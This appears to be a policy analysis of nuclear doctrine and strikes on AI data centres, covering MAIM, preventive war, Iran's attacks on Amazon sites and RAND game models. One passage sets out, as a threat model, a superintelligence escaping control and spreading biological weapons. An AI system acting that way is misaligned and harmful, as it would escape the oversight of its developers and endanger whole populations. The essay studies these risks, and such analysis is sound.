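The table below applies each of the three major doctrines to four attacks on the country that published it. "Covers" means the wording includes this kind of attack as a possible reason for nuclear use. "Excludes" means no published condition applies. "Leaves open" means the answer depends on a word the government has not defined.

| Attack | United States (2018 and 2022) | Russia (2024) | China (2025) |
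|---|---|---|---|
| A covert cyber operation spoils a training run | Leaves open, but a poor fit, since the public loses no service | Excludes, unless the damage disrupts nuclear forces | Excludes |
| Saboteurs cut a data centre's power supply | Leaves open; a long regional blackout would fit much better than one dark site | Excludes, unless the outage disrupts nuclear forces | Excludes |
| A missile hits one commercial data centre | Leaves open; the 2018 list includes infrastructure, but one building may not be "significant" | Covers if the missile is ballistic; otherwise leaves open whether the threat is "critical" | Excludes |
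| A strike hits computing that also serves military or nuclear command | Covers for nuclear command or warning (2018); leaves open for other military uses | Covers if the loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation; otherwise leaves open | Excludes in the text, but outsiders dispute whether China would keep to it |

The United States column contains no outright exclusion because the Pentagon deliberately left its list incomplete, so the lack of one is little evidence of what a president would do. An American official could fit almost any serious attack into the 2018 wording, so it is a weak guide to which attacks the government takes most seriously.

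Hendrycks and colleagues expect a worried rival to try covert methods first, and declared nuclear doctrines cover these methods least. A saboteur can degrade a training run without crossing any clear threshold, provided the damage doesn't spread to hospitals or warning systems. This supports the MAIM proposal's assumption that sabotage is possible without nuclear war. It also means that a state cannot rely on its published nuclear policy to deter such sabotage and may have to find another response.

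Strategists who suggest striking Chinese data centres can point to the last column, where every case is an exclusion. They would be relying on a Chinese pledge that many of their colleagues doubt. Before a war, American analysts have reasons to discount that pledge and assume the worst about China's arsenal, but a planner who wants to recommend a strike has a reason to believe the pledge.

No doctrine treats losing an AI race, without an attack, as a reason for nuclear use. The closest passage is in the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, which warns that a technological breakthrough could leave American nuclear forces or their command highly vulnerable. It says this would greatly affect American nuclear policy and the forces the country needs. That might mean more submarines or a lower threshold for nuclear use. The review does not suggest attacking whoever made the breakthrough.

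### When data centres also serve nuclear forces

The strongest case in the table depends on what else runs in the targeted data centre. Armed forces buy much of their computing from commercial cloud companies. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share contracts worth up to $9 billion for cloud services, including for secret and top-secret work. Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* refers to reports that the American military has used Anthropic's Claude for analysis, and notes that such models usually run on secure Amazon servers. But the companies keep their most sensitive government work in separate facilities, so a strike on an ordinary commercial site would usually miss it.

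Nuclear command is even more isolated. It consists of the satellites, radars, communications and staff that detect an attack, inform the president and transmit the order to launch. Outsiders do not know how much of it depends on commercial suppliers for power, fibre-optic cables or data processing. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not rule out using AI to sort satellite images or flag suspicious launches, and governments would need somewhere to run it.

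James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems "entanglement". American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones and help defences shoot them down. An enemy might attack the satellites to win a conventional battle, and Washington might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike.

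The same could happen with a data centre. Suppose a government strikes a site to stop a training run, and the building or its power line also carries data from a warning radar. The victim's officers lose that data just as missiles land on their territory. They know that an enemy planning a disarming first strike would begin by disabling their warning systems, and they may have only minutes to advise their leader. The attacker could call to say that its only target was the AI, but the officers would have little reason to trust a government that had just bombed them. Under their declared policies, both the United States and Russia reserve the right to respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons.

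A government could exploit this by placing part of its nuclear warning system in a data centre it wants to protect, much as Schelling imagined moving a missile to California. This would deter an attack only if rivals knew about it, and it would make the warning system dependent on a building that a fire or a faulty cooling pump could shut down. If a government instead separated the two completely, and convinced its rivals that it had, an accidental nuclear crisis would be less likely, but its data centres would be less risky for rivals to attack.

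### What Russia did when Ukraine tested its thresholds

Russia offers the best recent evidence of how a nuclear-armed state behaves when an enemy does something its nuclear doctrine appears to cover. On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region, and within two weeks Ukraine claimed to control more than 1,000 square kilometres. No foreign army had occupied Russian territory since the Second World War. Russia responded with conventional forces, later joined by North Korean soldiers, and took until the following spring to push nearly all the Ukrainians out.

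When the incursion began, the 2020 doctrine was in force, and few people would have argued that the loss of some border villages threatened the existence of the Russian state. The new doctrine is a better test because Ukraine still held part of Kursk when Putin approved it in November, so a foreign army was already violating the territorial integrity that the new wording protected. The Belfer Center notes that he signed it as Ukraine struck the Bryansk region with longer-range American missiles. Those were ballistic missiles, which the first of the five conditions covers, and they came from a nuclear-armed supporter. Two days later, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it carried no nuclear warhead.

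Ukraine has also attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. On 1 June 2025 it launched 117 drones from trucks that its agents had parked near several air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The aircraft hit included Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia answered with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities.

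These cases show that Putin's actual threshold was higher than a literal reading of his published one suggests. They are good evidence against assuming that a strike on a data centre would bring a nuclear response merely because the text allows one. A state that did not use nuclear weapons when one of its regions was occupied and its bombers were burned would be unlikely to use them over one commercial building, at least in similar circumstances.

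The circumstances of the attack matter, however. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed its drones with a disarming strike. Russia kept its silos and submarines, so the attack came nowhere near preventing nuclear retaliation, which is what the third condition covers. Russia also had plenty of conventional missiles to respond with, and using nuclear weapons would have risked its relations with China and India. The bombers were an ordinary military target because they had been launching conventional missiles at Ukraine for years. If the United States had destroyed them, Russian officers would have had much more reason to fear that their silos were next.

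The lack of a nuclear response also does not mean that the danger was small. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 50 percent if Russia's army in southern Ukraine faced encirclement. The army withdrew in good order, so the estimate was never tested. Leaders who conclude from Kursk that nuclear threats are empty might act more boldly against a rival whose real threshold is lower.

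India and Pakistan provide a similar but shorter test. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan replied with conventional weapons, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day. Here both sides had nuclear weapons, so fear of a nuclear reply may have restrained Pakistan as well as India.

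### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran became the first state known to have deliberately attacked large commercial data centres in wartime. Its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) quotes Amazon as reporting structural damage, lost power and water damage from the fire-fighting. The disruption was local. Amazon spreads each region's work over at least three groups of buildings up to 100 kilometres apart, and it told customers to move to other regions.

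Republic World describes a later Iranian attack on Amazon's operations in Bahrain, after the Revolutionary Guards had threatened other American companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. According to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), the Guards called the strike retaliation for an American attack on the site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which Iran is still building. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) also reports the claim of destruction, which Bahrain had not confirmed. By mid-September, though, Amazon was unable to restore its Bahrain facility and one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one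 UAE data zone* (2026).

The United States did not respond with nuclear weapons. It was already fighting Iran, and the accounts by AP, Republic World and Daily Pakistan describe no American reprisal specifically for the data centres. Any response could have been part of the existing bombing campaign, so it is hard to say how much Washington minded losing them.

The American wording of 2018 applies to this case because it includes attacks on the infrastructure of "partners", and the Emirates and Bahrain are both partners. The Pentagon promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their non-proliferation commitments, but the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025. The text therefore left a nuclear response open, but in practice the idea was far-fetched because the attacks stopped some customers' services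 and threatened nobody's survival.

The case shows that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets and justify this by pointing to their military use. The Guards said that the sites supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence activities. An attacker can make that claim without knowing which servers do military work, and the claim will get easier to make as armed forces buy more AI. Iran's stated reason for choosing a data centre in July was an attack on a power plant, not an AI race. Governments might therefore lose important computing in a war that began over something else.

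The damage also bears on *q*, the amount by which a strike changes the chance of losing the race. In March, Amazon could shift most of the work elsewhere. After repeated attacks, it still could not restore one whole facility six months after the first drone attack. But these were cloud sites serving banks, government agencies and businesses, and no company is known to have been training a frontier model in them. A developer that lost its largest training site could not move the work to another region if no other site had enough free chips.

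Iran has no nuclear weapons and the buildings were outside the United States, so the episode is almost no evidence of how Washington would respond to a Chinese missile strike on New Carlisle.

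## Why might losing an AI race look like a threat to survival?

Iran attacked Amazon's data centres during a war it was already fighting. A government that struck a rival's AI program in peacetime would be starting the conflict itself, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear for its own survival would drive it to do so. Their case for MAIM rests on three premises:

1. A rival that builds superintelligence endangers every other state, whether or not it can control what it builds.
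2. Other governments will see the danger while they can still do something about it.
3. They will sabotage or attack the rival's program rather than wait.

They conclude that fear of sabotage will deter any government from seeking sole control of superintelligence. They don't predict nuclear war, and they think even missile strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary, because hackers and insiders could sabotage the programs instead. But their list of what a desperate state might do ends with threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the states most capable of this sabotage have nuclear weapons.

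### Two ways to lose

Suppose an American company builds a superintelligence and loses control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how such a system could take over humanoid robots, make biological weapons and spread them. China would suffer as badly as the United States, so it would have a reason to stop the project even if it fully trusted American intentions.

If the company keeps control, the United States might gain one of two levels of advantage described by Hendrycks and colleagues. With "subnuclear dominance" it could subdue rivals while leaving their nuclear forces intact, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly" it could overcome their nuclear forces too, and every other government would exist at its mercy.

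They also explain why a small lead might grow. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person, that design the next generation of AI with no human help. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A government that started six months behind could then end up years behind. Leaders who believed this would face a deadline, which they would not if their lead were eroding slowly.

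The argument leaves out some milder outcomes. The company might keep control of a system that was useful but not overwhelming, and CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. Washington might also have overwhelming power and choose not to use it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that even a United States certain of defeating China might not think a confrontation worthwhile. It would divert resources from rapid economic growth and end profitable trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads could still destroy American cities.

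Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect "near-total disempowerment" if the United States alone built superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power.

The risk of war depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on whether they are right. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist whose chapter on averting such attacks appears in the same collection as Perry World House's *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, makes this point about both the speed of AI progress and its consequences. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it.

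RAND's crisis exercises provide some evidence that such expectations affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of games in which participants advised the American government during an imagined AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, participants in an exercise do not bear the consequences of their advice, and people who already favour tough policies may be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

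China's leaders may not share the fear. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy it and count on using it better. An attack on American laboratories would then destroy what Chinese spies were trying to steal. He adds that Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI that belonged to a private company. Delaney replies that China has so few chips that it might remain far behind even with a stolen copy of the model. That seems right if the advantage comes from running millions of copies at once, but less so if it comes from a few discoveries.

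### Seeing the danger in time

China would have to notice the threat before it could act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues think an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Delaney also expects China to follow American progress closely, and he thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would give it time to respond. A faster one might catch China unprepared, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

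A state that steals a laboratory's test results must still predict how the next model will affect the balance of power, which Delaney considers far harder than the espionage. He also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model can grow into superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be surprised by superintelligence even after watching its whole development.

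It is also unclear when a government should act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no comparable event marks the point at which a training run becomes dangerous. Soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, IAPS co-founder Peter Wildeford argued that rivals would not know exactly how far a project had advanced, or whether sabotage would do more than delay it. Delaney adds that the United States could enlarge its training runs gradually and never give China an obvious reason to attack.

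Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to their critics in the magazine AI Frontiers in September 2025. Delaney considered both the criticisms and the reply, and gives two reasons why vague limits might still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if they never fired. China could also show where its limits were by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

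The first of these answers is fairly persuasive. The second is riskier, because the United States would learn where the limit was only after an attack. Its leaders would then have to decide whether the attack was a warning or the start of a larger campaign, perhaps without being sure who was responsible.

### Why a promise of restraint might not help

Theories of preventive war try to explain why two countries might fight even though war would harm both and a deal would seem better. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy argued that a state losing ground to a rising adversary fears having to bargain from weakness later or fight on worse terms. He treated this fear as one of several pressures towards war. It grows stronger if the decline is large and fast, if leaders think a later war is likely, and if they are willing to take risks.

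In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why such states don't simply agree on terms, since war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a rising state cannot make a believable promise about what it will do once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Two states dispute something worth 100 in total, 20 of it this year and 80 in later years. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war now, which would settle the whole dispute, but only a 20 percent chance if it waits a year. War costs each side 10.

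Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the declining state and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the rising state, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them 60 and 40. But the rising state can hand over at most 20 this year, so it would have to promise 40 more from later years. Once those years arrive, the declining state could expect only 0.2 × 80 − 10 = 6 from a war, and the rising state would have no reason to give it much more than that. Waiting is therefore worth about 20 + 6 = 26 to the declining state, compared with 50 from fighting now, so it attacks even though neither side has misunderstood anything.

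Superintelligence would be an extreme version of this problem. Treaties survive partly because each party can punish the other for breaking them, and a decisive strategic advantage would remove that ability. Delaney considers whether the United States could build a rule into its AI systems that they must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block attempts to build a system without the rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. Mueller considers more familiar reassurances, such as joint development projects and openness about what each side is building. He thinks they work best when the benefits continue for as long as both sides behave well. Such reassurances would give China some protection during the race, but little after the United States had won it.

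Fearon's argument depends on war stopping the shift in power. In the example, victory settles everything, but a strike on a data centre may only delay the owner until it rebuilds. The attacker would then face the same choice against an angrier rival.

Leaders have also felt this pressure and resisted it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government had a nuclear monopoly until 1949, expected to lose it, and did not attack. Moral restraint was probably not the only reason, since the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. The United States later considered attacking China's nuclear program and again held back.

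### How losses change the choice

The theory so far assumes that leaders weigh risks coolly. Psychologists have found that people tend to take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200 pounds, but 92 percent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 percent took the certain 3,000.

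A government may accept more risk to keep its rank than to improve it. In Jervis's interpretation, Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 because they thought peace meant certain decline. A Chinese leader who thought China was certain to lose the AI race might also prefer a dangerous gamble.

But Kahneman and Tversky asked individuals hypothetical questions about money, while governments decide in groups. Nuclear war would be a loss too. The effect also depends on how certain the loss seems. If China's leaders thought they had a fair chance of catching up, waiting would also be a gamble, and the tendency to gamble when facing a loss could lead them to wait. This is another reason China's confidence in its ability to follow fast matters.

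Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to make governments reckless. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of their own systems if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Their comparison is a warning about how governments might behave, and no government is known to have adopted such a limit for AI.

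### When would a strike pay?

The earlier comparison of *p* × *W* with *q* × *L* left out some costs. Even if no nuclear war followed, an attacker might face sanctions, lost trade and retaliation against its own data centres. If *c* stands for these other costs, a strike pays when

*q* × *L* > *p* × *W* + *c*

As before, *q* is the cut in the rival's chance of winning, *p* is the added chance of nuclear war, *L* is the harm if the rival wins, and *W* is the harm from nuclear war.

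Suppose *W* is 100, *c* is 2, and the strike cuts the rival's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If the strike adds a 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 100 + 2 = 7, so the strike is worthwhile only if *L* is greater than 7 / 0.3, or about 23. A leader would therefore strike if they thought losing the race would be a quarter as bad as nuclear war, but not if they thought it would be a fifth as bad. If the strike adds a 30 percent chance of nuclear war, the right-hand side is 32 and *L* must exceed about 107, so the strike is not worthwhile even for a leader who thinks losing would be as bad as nuclear war.

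The table gives the smallest *L* that would justify a strike.

| Added chance of nuclear war | If the strike cuts the rival's chance by 30 points | If it cuts it by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 | 30 |
| 5 percent | 23 | 70 |
| 15 percent | 57 | 170 |
| 30 percent | 107 | 320 |

Any figure above 100 means that losing would have to be worse than nuclear war. The slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the belief that it would be.

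Beliefs about *L*, the harm from losing, matter most when escalation seems unlikely. If the chance of escalation is 5 percent, two leaders who disagree only about *L* can reach opposite decisions, but at 30 percent nearly all leaders would reach the same one. The winner-take-all framing is therefore much more likely to lead to covert sabotage than to a missile attack, since a hidden attack appears to carry a smaller *p*. But a leader who misjudges *p*, believing the added risk is 1 percent when it is 15, might order an attack he would have rejected had he known the true risk.

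The numbers are also based on the assumption that not striking is safe. Levy's point about the likelihood of a later war changes the calculation. If leaders already expect to fight the rival within ten years, *p* is only the nuclear risk of acting now minus the nuclear risk of waiting. It could be close to zero, or even negative if they think a later war would be more likely to go nuclear.

Mueller gives some reasons to expect restraint. Leaders usually avoid wars they know to be very risky, and he sees no reason deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. In July 2025 he and three other researchers, led by Zachary Burdette, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about six ways AI could cause the next big war and concluded that it probably won't.

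But Mueller is more worried about limited attacks. Hacking a laboratory or recruiting an insider puts few of the attacker's people in danger and may cost very little, so even a small chance of success can make it worth trying. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large bombing campaign against American or Chinese data centres, but they would do little to deter sabotage below some threshold that neither side can identify in advance. He also mentions that a state that has already reached AGI might attack its rivals to preserve its lead, a danger that discussions of the laggard tend to miss. Such a state would have more powerful tools for an attack.

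### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

MAIM takes its name and much of its appeal from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other after being attacked. But a country that starts a nuclear war loses its cities, while one whose training run fails after sabotage loses time and money and may try again.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat would still work because rivals could keep repeating it and the target could not protect itself. They estimate that putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

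*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), challenged the proposal in the month it appeared, assessing its analogy with nuclear deterrence and the implications for policy. Mueller cites the commentary for the idea that a state losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own program if it could damage the leader's in return, much as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. The threat of retaliation in kind would therefore not deter China from attacking American AI if China were behind. The United States would have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on other targets, and Beijing might not believe it. If Beijing attacked anyway, Washington would have to back down or carry out a threat that brought the two countries closer to nuclear war.

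Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected disempowerment, would act and delay American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these by his 70 percent estimate that China would expect disempowerment gives about a 25 percent chance that events would follow the sequence MAIM predicts.

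The same figures imply a roughly 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. The chance that this would lead to nuclear war is lower, because Washington might keep building at protected sites without retaliating heavily. Delaney's numbers are personal guesses, but they show that an observer can doubt that MAIM would keep the peace and find the prospect of sabotage alarming for that reason.

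The methods on Delaney's list become more dangerous, and in his view much less likely, as the attacker escalates. The list runs from cyberattacks to sabotage by hired criminals, assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, small nuclear weapons used against AI sites, and large nuclear weapons exploded high above the United States to burn out electronics across the continent. He thinks a determined China could slow American AI fairly well without nuclear weapons, so using them would be hard to justify unless everything else had failed. He also notes that attacks on AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

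*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes measures to keep sabotage from growing into a wider war. Governments would tell each other in advance which actions they considered more serious, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect the sites to confirm that they were only serving customers. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers enforcing controls on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Inspections could serve either approach, but the papers disagree over whether China and the United States would accept them without the threat of sabotage.

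### RAND's models of the race

Two RAND papers use game theory to study why governments might compete even when both would be better off cooperating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between steady development and an accelerated program that neglects safety. One of them will reach AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the other a smaller amount, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes the same loss on both, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

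A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), minus the shared cost. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain before that cost is 0.2 × 80 = 16. When the shared cost is below 16, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. When the cost is above 16, steady development by both is stable, but a race is stable too, because each country will still accelerate if it expects the other to.

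In a longer version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the ordinary profits from steady development then matter more. This implies that restraint will be hardest to maintain when both governments think AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues also stress that threatening to punish cheating works only if countries can detect the cheating.

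Their model is about speed, and neither country in it can attack the other. They assume that *B* is greater than zero, so the country in second place still gains something from AGI. A government that thought losing meant destruction would put *B* far below zero, widening the gap between *A* and *B* and making the race harder to stop. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result would change if the countries perceived the stakes differently, or if the second country gained by learning from the first. Mueller thinks that China may hold such a view.

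Root's (2026) model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* comes closer to MAIM because it allows sabotage. Root finds that the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but that each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes this worse. Root finds the same over repeated rounds, although repetition can help cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Such results depend heavily on the payoffs that the modeller chooses. Root also finds that a shared and growing risk of catastrophe could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on keeping dangerous AI from spreading. If the model is right about sabotage, though, it weakens the case for MAIM, because governments would carry out the attacks that the threat is meant to make unnecessary.

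Other RAND researchers would rather make an attack less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage makes an all-out race dangerous for the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it, so that it can survive surprises and keep its options open. The strategy's name recalls nuclear forces built to ride out an attack, so that a president does not have to launch on a warning that might be false.

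In the strike calculation, spare data centres and protected copies of model weights reduce *q* for a Chinese attacker. Defences against new weapons reduce *L* for the United States, which gives Washington less reason to strike China. Neither measure requires trust between the two governments. But the strategy assumes that defences can keep pace with a rival's AI, and anyone who expects a decade of progress in a year will doubt that.

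Resilience is also expensive, and Mueller warns that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that even rumours of a fortified project could persuade rivals that its owner was seeking dominance, and they want governments to agree not to build such sites. A government that followed the Rideout strategy would have to convince Beijing that its spare capacity was meant to survive an attack. If it failed, China might strike before the work was finished.

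## Why might a secure nuclear arsenal make falling behind tolerable?

A country with nuclear weapons may already have much of the protection that the Rideout strategy would try to build. If its arsenal can survive any attack, a rival with far better AI still cannot invade it without losing cities of its own. Losing the race would then do much less harm, so *L* would be small and the country would have little reason to risk war to stop its rival. This objection comes from the theory of the nuclear revolution.

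In the earlier example of a strike with a 5 percent chance of escalation, *L* had to be above about 23 to justify striking, on a scale where nuclear war is 100. A leader who expected defeat to end in conquest might put *L* at 60 and strike. The same leader might put *L* at 10 and wait if they trusted the arsenal to prevent conquest.

### From Brodie to Jervis

Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist who turned to nuclear strategy after Hiroshima, argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that armed forces had existed mainly to win wars and would now have to exist mainly to prevent them. He concluded that the United States first had to make sure it could retaliate in kind (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He thought the bomb would encourage aggression if an attacker didn't have to fear retaliation.

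Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* why nuclear missiles changed war so much. In earlier wars, a government usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's people. With nuclear missiles, it can destroy cities even while losing every battle, so winning on the battlefield no longer protects the winner's population.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz distinguished between defence, which makes an attack hard to carry out, and deterrence, which threatens to punish the attacker. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that a state relying on deterrence does not need to match its rival's forces. He thought that once leaders are asking whether they would lose two cities or ten, they stop thinking about running risks and start looking for ways to avoid them. He also expected the victim of an invasion to care more about keeping its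 land than the invader cared about taking it.

Waltz's argument about technology is the most relevant to AI. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its longer-range guns made older battleships obsolete because battleships fight each other. Missiles don't, so a better American missile does not make a Soviet one useless. The older missile only has to survive until its owner fires it, which Waltz considered a much simpler problem. He made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. On this view, a state can tolerate a rival's lead in AI unless the lead produces something like that breakthrough. Waltz (1990) later wrote in *Nuclear myths and political realities* that nuclear weapons offer their owners the possibility of security at reasonable cost.

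Jervis drew the fullest set of predictions from these ideas in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war if neither side can prevent the other's retaliation by striking first. Under those conditions, he expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and little eagerness to push a bargaining advantage to the limit. He also expected political outcomes to depend little on which side had the stronger forces. This last prediction is the most reassuring for a country that is losing an AI race, because it covers disputes that stop well short of invasion.

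One objection, known as the stability-instability paradox, is that two governments may feel free to start a conventional war if both are sure it would stay conventional. Jervis replied that the chance of escalation is never zero, since a government might launch a small nuclear strike on purpose or a weapon by accident. Even a small chance should make leaders careful, because the damage would be so great. Charles Glaser, a political scientist who helped develop the theory, agrees with the main point but thinks Jervis underrated the value of strong conventional forces.

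### A wrestling match and an auction

Fearon showed why a rising state's promises might not prevent a war, but he is much less worried about AI than that argument might suggest. His 2025 chapter in the Perry World House collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, applies the idea of the nuclear revolution to AI. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence because he wants his argument to hold however powerful the technology becomes.

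He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the result even if the weaker wrestler cares far more about winning. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A government that is losing the conventional war still has its missiles, so it can keep raising the bid. How much each side cares about the outcome therefore matters at least as much as the balance of forces.

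President Kennedy received advice based on similar reasoning in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in West Berlin. The historian Gavin, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes a paper by Schelling that Kennedy read that month. Schelling argued that if the West had to use nuclear weapons over Berlin, the purpose should be to convince Moscow that the danger of general war was rising, and that destroying the target would be incidental. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the paper had made a deep impression on the president. Gavin warns that the Soviets might have mistaken such a signal for the start of a much larger attack. If states compete by raising the risk of nuclear war and war breaks out, both suffer, including the one willing to risk less.

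Fearon's main example of a weak bidder is North Korea. By his figures, South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many, and all three have far larger economies. He argues that before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they don't make it easier to depose Kim Jong Un if some North Korean missiles would survive an American attack, and they haven't enabled Washington to make him give up his nuclear program. Fearon suggests that Kim cares more about keeping power than any of the three larger countries cares about removing him.

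North Korea is good evidence that a poor and backward state can be safe from invasion, but weaker evidence about how much of that safety comes from the bomb. It did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006, and by then it had survived for more than fifty years after the Korean War. It had a treaty with China and enough artillery to devastate Seoul, a danger that Fearon mentions in a note. In 1994, when North Korea had at most one or two bombs, the Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site and decided against it. Iraq and Libya are a useful comparison because neither had nuclear weapons. American forces overthrew Iraq's government in 2003, and NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow Libya's in 2011. But neither country had Chinese protection or could threaten a city the way North Korea threatens Seoul.

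### What an AI lead could still buy

In the past, a richer country could usually buy a bigger army and use it to take territory. Fearon argues that this no longer works against a country with a secure nuclear arsenal. If AGI made the American economy many times larger than China's, the United States could afford far more drones, ships and missiles, but it still could not march on Beijing without risking its own cities. He argues that the extra wealth would not give the United States much more power to coerce China either. A nuclear state can respond to any threat to something it cares enough about by raising the risk of nuclear war. AI might create new ways to hurt a distant population, but the two countries can already hurt each other on a nearly world-ending scale.

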